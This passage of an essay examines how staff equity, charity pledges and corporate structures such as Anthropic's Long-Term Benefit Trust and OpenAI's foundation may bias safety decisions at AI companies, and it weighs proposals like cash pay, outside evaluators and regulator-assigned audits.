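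Anthropic tells its critics that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Amodei went further at the listing, promising that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI unless the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to slow down in general and still hold back a model that fails its tests, but Amodei's promise then depends on who decides whether a model has failed.

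Altman has also said publicly that competition between AI companies is bad and that this is a time for more caution. Chief executives may say this because they mean it, or because they want rivals to slow down too. Neither man's statement can show whether the shares affect his company's decisions, because he could make the same promise sincerely even if the shares had distorted his judgement.

### What would count as a measurement

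Neither these cases nor the experiments and the studies of other professions measure how much equity changes a judgement about AI safety. They make some effect plausible, but we can't tell from them whether an evaluator with $10 million in shares would approve one in a hundred of the dangerous models she would otherwise have stopped, or one in three.

An AI company could cheaply test whether employees' shareholdings affect their safety judgements. It could give evaluators with large and small holdings the same test results from an invented model and ask each to estimate the probability of serious harm. It could tell some that the model came from their own company and others that it came from a firm in which they had no financial interest. If the people with the most shares were unusually lenient only towards their own company's model, general optimism about AI could not easily explain the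 difference. Loyalty to colleagues could still explain part of it, so the researchers would have to compare people with similar jobs and years of service.

Even then, the comparison could hide a real effect. Early employees tend to own the most shares, and at Anthropic most of them came from the AI safety community, so the people with the largest stakes may also have been the most worried to begin with. It would be better to compare people who joined a few months apart, just before and just after a jump in the company's value. They would probably have arrived with similar opinions, but the earlier hires would, by chance, have several times as much to lose.

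## Proposals for separating safety judgements from money at AI companies

The US Supreme Court took away the Ohio mayor's $12 without measuring how much it had affected his verdicts. AI companies could likewise separate safety judgements from money before anyone has measured how much equity affects them. Some proposals change how a company pays its staff, and others give people outside the company part of the decision.

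### Cash instead of shares

Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators only in cash to remove the conflict he described. An evaluator could then report a danger without making herself poorer, and the company would keep the people who know its models best.

Scholl's proposal to replace equity with cash covers only evaluators. If a company has 1,000 employees who each earn $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity, and 50 of them are evaluators, it would need another $30 million a year in cash. One reader of his essay thought the proposal would be expensive. Replacing the equity of all 1,000 employees would take $600 million a year. Another reader thought OpenAI could probably raise even that much, and since its listing Anthropic certainly could.

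Finding people who will accept the terms may be harder. If the share price triples, an engineer who took $600,000 in shares has $1.8 million, while an evaluator who took the same amount in cash still has $600,000. Good engineers might avoid the evaluator's job unless the company paid them extra. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, the company would also have to forbid its evaluators to buy them.

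One reader, who had suggested a similar plan to several people before Scholl's essay appeared, described the best objection they knew of. When an evaluator with shares calls for a delay, her colleagues can see that she will lose money too, so they have reason to believe her. They also treat her as part of their group. If the company pays evaluators differently, other staff may start to see them as a rival group and ignore their warnings.

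The argument about credibility is based only on the warnings that people give. In the earlier invented example, owning shares made an evaluator's warnings much rarer but no more convincing. The argument about belonging is stronger, since a warning is useless if nobody acts on it. But the loyalty that makes colleagues listen to an evaluator can also make her reluctant to disappoint them, as it apparently did with the flat-fee agents that Moore and colleagues studied.

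Someone replied that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that an evaluator's popularity makes no difference. The reader who had raised the objection agreed, but did not expect companies to manage risk that well, and still concluded that AI companies should ideally pay evaluators in cash.

Paying evaluators in cash would not remove the financial stake of the managers who receive their reports. Those managers usually own more shares and make the final decision. To remove the stake from the whole decision, a company would have to extend cash pay to its senior executives, who would give up far more than an engineer would.

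Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and an unpaid evaluator might take money from someone with worse motives. It would also be hard to award the prize for a correct warning if the company then held the model back, since events might never prove the warning right.

### Accepting the shares for now

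Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, took a job at Anthropic working on Claude's character and values. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable accepting equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train or release.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and could do harm in two ways. The shares might bias his beliefs, for instance about the results of a safety evaluation. Or he might understand the situation correctly and still choose what was best for a shareholder over what was best for the world. Refusing the equity would do much to prevent both, though he noted that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. Refusing would also show outsiders that he had no such stake, but he cared more about whether he was actually biased.

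He decided to accept the equity for now. He could give some of the money away, and he thought many people who shared his values should be glad that some of Anthropic's staff had accepted equity. He also wanted security, time, the freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that not all of these reasons were altruistic.

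Carlsmith planned to keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and to sell or give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed enough. He also meant to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. This is sensible, because he would then have less to fear from an unwelcome finding.

The plan's weakness is that he would reconsider it while he still owned the shares, which might be worth much more by then. He could guard against this by listing in advance the changes that would make him sell, such as gaining a say over releases, and giving the list to a friend with no stake in the company.

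Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Paying safety staff the same total amount in cash would be different from expecting them to give up their equity without compensation. Many strong researchers care about both safety and money, and a large pay cut might push them into jobs making models more powerful.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they could not recall thinking about their shares when they argued for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and research on the bias blind spot supports this. The employee's better argument was that friends, colleagues and a secure, respected job distort people's thinking far more than shares do. That may well be true, but it is a reason to address both the social pressure and the shares.

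### Money promised to charity

Anthropic's founders have kept their equity and promised most of it to good causes. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, all seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic equity and puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, a founder who kept the promise would have about $4 billion left.

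A founder's pledge to donate her money could reduce bias because she gives up the things she would have bought for herself. But a stake is anything a person can gain or lose, and a founder who wants to cure malaria may care about the charity's money as much as her own. In Mayraz's formula, her belief depends on how much she values each outcome, regardless of how she plans to spend the money.

A good cause might even make the bias harder to notice, as Moore and colleagues suspected loyalty does. Someone who hopes to save lives with the proceeds of a release can't put her enthusiasm for it down to greed. Moore and colleagues' experiments did not involve charitable money, so this is only a guess.

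Anthropic also adds to its employees' donations. According to the employee who played down the effect of equity, relatively early staff can donate up to half their equity and the company adds three times that amount, while later staff can donate up to a quarter and the company adds an equal amount.

Suppose an early employee owns 100,000 shares and pledges half to charity. If the company also makes its contribution in shares, adding 150,000, charities will receive 200,000 and she will keep 50,000. Before the pledge, a $10 fall in the share price would have cost her $1 million. Now it would cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. If she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents for herself, the pledge has increased her stake in the share price.

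The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, and accepted that the pledged money still biased them. But they thought their own shares added very little to this bias, because colleagues with vastly more money wanted to support similar causes. They estimated that if they had owned no shares, they would still have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If that is right, an evaluator paid entirely in cash may still hope for a high share price because it would benefit charities she admires.

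Donating the shares immediately would do more than promising them, provided the charity sold them at once, because the donor would then have no reason to care about their price. The founders' promise is also less firm than the employee's. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that her pledge is not legally binding.

### Telling people about a family fortune

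Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. In an online discussion about his plans to help develop safety standards for AI, he said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning his wife's position, unless he was sure the other person already knew. He did not plan to reveal exactly how much equity she had. Because of the conflict, he also considered limiting himself to advice, with no formal powers, or giving up this kind of work.

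Scholl told Karnofsky that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was influencing national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he had tried to turn the equity into cash.

Karnofsky has said that he does not dismiss the conflict or claim that it has no effect on his views. He objects when people infer from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue, and says they have been wrong more than once. He is right that people can't infer his views from his marriage, but it is still a reason to check his arguments.

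His openness is better than silence, but the experiments on disclosure suggest it won't protect people much unless they can get advice elsewhere. An official who hears about the equity at the start of a meeting can seek a second opinion, but the people who later live under the policy weren't there to hear about it. Karnofsky later led the development of the version of Anthropic's safety policy published in February 2026, according to Transformer. In that role, recusal or divestment would have given outsiders more assurance than disclosure.

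### Anthropic's trustees

A company can also give power to people who have no financial stake in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that ordinary company law makes directors answer to shareholders, while members of the public whom a dangerous AI system could harm have no say. Anthropic created a trust with five "financially disinterested" members, who now have the power to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

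The board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees were to elect their successors. The current chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. Shortly before the listing, the other trustees were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds can ask hard questions, but they may depend on Anthropic's staff, who own shares, to explain test results.

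The trustees have no direct power to stop a release. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace those who refused. It isn't clear that the directors would have made the decision to release it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board.

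An empty board seat could also have put the decision to release a model in the hands of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had billions of dollars at stake, even if no director was corrupt and no evaluator was dishonest. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four places on the board in early October 2026. If those three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

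The founders hold their 50.1% of the general vote through a single share with no financial value. It lets them choose the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This arrangement makes it harder for impatient investors to force a release, but it gives control to the seven founders, who have some of the largest holdings. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the founders' control would last only while three of them kept a minimum number of shares. Lichtenberg says a founder can give away 98% of their holding and keep a say. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price. Apparently, a founder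 couldn't keep that vote without keeping some financial stake.

### Whether investors should be able to overrule the trustees

Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, so that mistakes in an untried design could be corrected. Shareholders, who have a financial stake, can therefore in principle overrule trustees who were chosen for having none. In early October, loops complained that the agreement governing the trust was still secret, so outsiders could not check how this worked.

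Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and his colleague Idan Reiter think the power to overrule trustees is a strength. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their paper, which uses the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and state pension funds sold its shares. Unilever eventually gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

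Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to avoid such a disaster because they know that shareholders can remove them. He says the trustees can push the company in one direction, but not too far. That is reassuring for investors, but it worries people concerned about a catastrophe, because the trustees might back down when safety is very expensive, which is the very situation the company created them for. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given outsiders this kind of power over investors, too few to show whether the benefit is worth the risk.

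### OpenAI's foundation

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

Fried says the directors made OpenAI less safe by trying to make it safer. But an independent review found that they acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of safety concerns, so the episode may be weak evidence of how staff would respond to a warning about a dangerous model. Nor do we know how many employees signed for the sake of their shares. Some may have thought the board was wrong or liked working for Altman. The case does show that a board's legal authority can have very little effect if the staff refuse to accept it.

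OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. An agreement with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this power is more direct than any that Anthropic's trustees have. However, Altman or someone he designates first judges whether the model is safe enough, with advice from an internal group, and the committee can then step in.

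Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement offers better protection than earlier proposals. But she worries that many of the same people sit on both boards, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano also attends meetings of the commercial board, but has no vote there.

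The foundation also owns 26% of the business. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, that stake was worth $130 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 5% would have left the foundation with $6.5 billion less for charity. Even a director who will never own shares might hesitate to support such a delay. The foundation could reduce the problem by selling its stake gradually, but would then have less influence as a shareholder.

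William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that at least some of the people making any decision that risks a disaster should have no conflict of interest. He doubts that people who have worked hard on a system, even on its safety, can think critically about what might go wrong, though he would not exclude them from the decision. He was uneasy that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule its safety advisers. He also pointed out that the company could dismiss an adviser who disagreed and then, under the leaving agreements it used at the time, threaten her equity if she spoke about it.

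### Evaluators from outside

People outside an AI company can repeat its tests or examine its reasoning. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also plans to have some outside evaluators work inside the company.

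A rule against financial interests is a good start, but it may miss donations from employees, which Karnofsky has acknowledged could become a major source of money for possible reviewers. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, does accept money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in March 2026, several other safety organisations had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of the organisation Karnofsky co-founded.)

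An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company still needs the company's permission to do its work, so if it hopes to be invited back, it has an institutional stake in keeping the company happy. METR, for example, could study Anthropic's research data only because Anthropic gave it access. METR still published its criticism, so dependence on access does not guarantee a lenient report.

Outsiders may also think too much like insiders. Many of the people who evaluate AI companies share a philosophy, friends and former employers with the people they evaluate. Reviewers without these ties would be less likely to share their blind spots, but they might know less about AI. They would learn a great deal by working inside the company for months, but in that time they might grow fond of the people whose model they were judging.

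### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which applies from January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the Act does not require them to involve any.

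The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair, since a company shouldn't be fined for every honest mistake, but it means the rule applies mainly to people who lie. It will do little about an evaluator whose shares have led her to a wrong but defensible conclusion. The Act is more useful to her colleagues, because it protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

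The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, and a voluntary code published in 2025 asks them to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Companies would normally choose these evaluators themselves, but the Act also lets the European Commission test a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

### Borrowing the rules from Gujarat

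In Gujarat, false pollution reports fell sharply once factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors and once other engineers checked the auditors' work. AI companies, by contrast, usually decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and how much confidential evidence the public may see. METR refuses money from the companies, but this doesn't address their control over these decisions.

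A government could copy more of the system by having each AI company pay a fixed amount into a fund, which a regulator could use to pay an evaluator it assigns from an approved list. The law could guarantee the evaluator access to the model and the relevant records, so that an unwelcome verdict would not affect its chance of seeing the next model. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. The regulator could read the full report, even if the company had good security reasons for keeping parts of it from the public.

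Some of this would be harder than measuring smoke. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could easily check a reading. Two teams can also rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, but they may disagree about whether the test resembles a real attack. Few organisations can do this work, and some of their staff used to work together, so choosing at random among three or four of them gives much less independence than choosing among many audit firms.

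Repeating a company's tests would catch false reporting more reliably than it would catch a sincere choice of the wrong tests. To catch the wrong choice of tests, the assigned evaluators would need the freedom to design their own tests and enough time to run them before the release.
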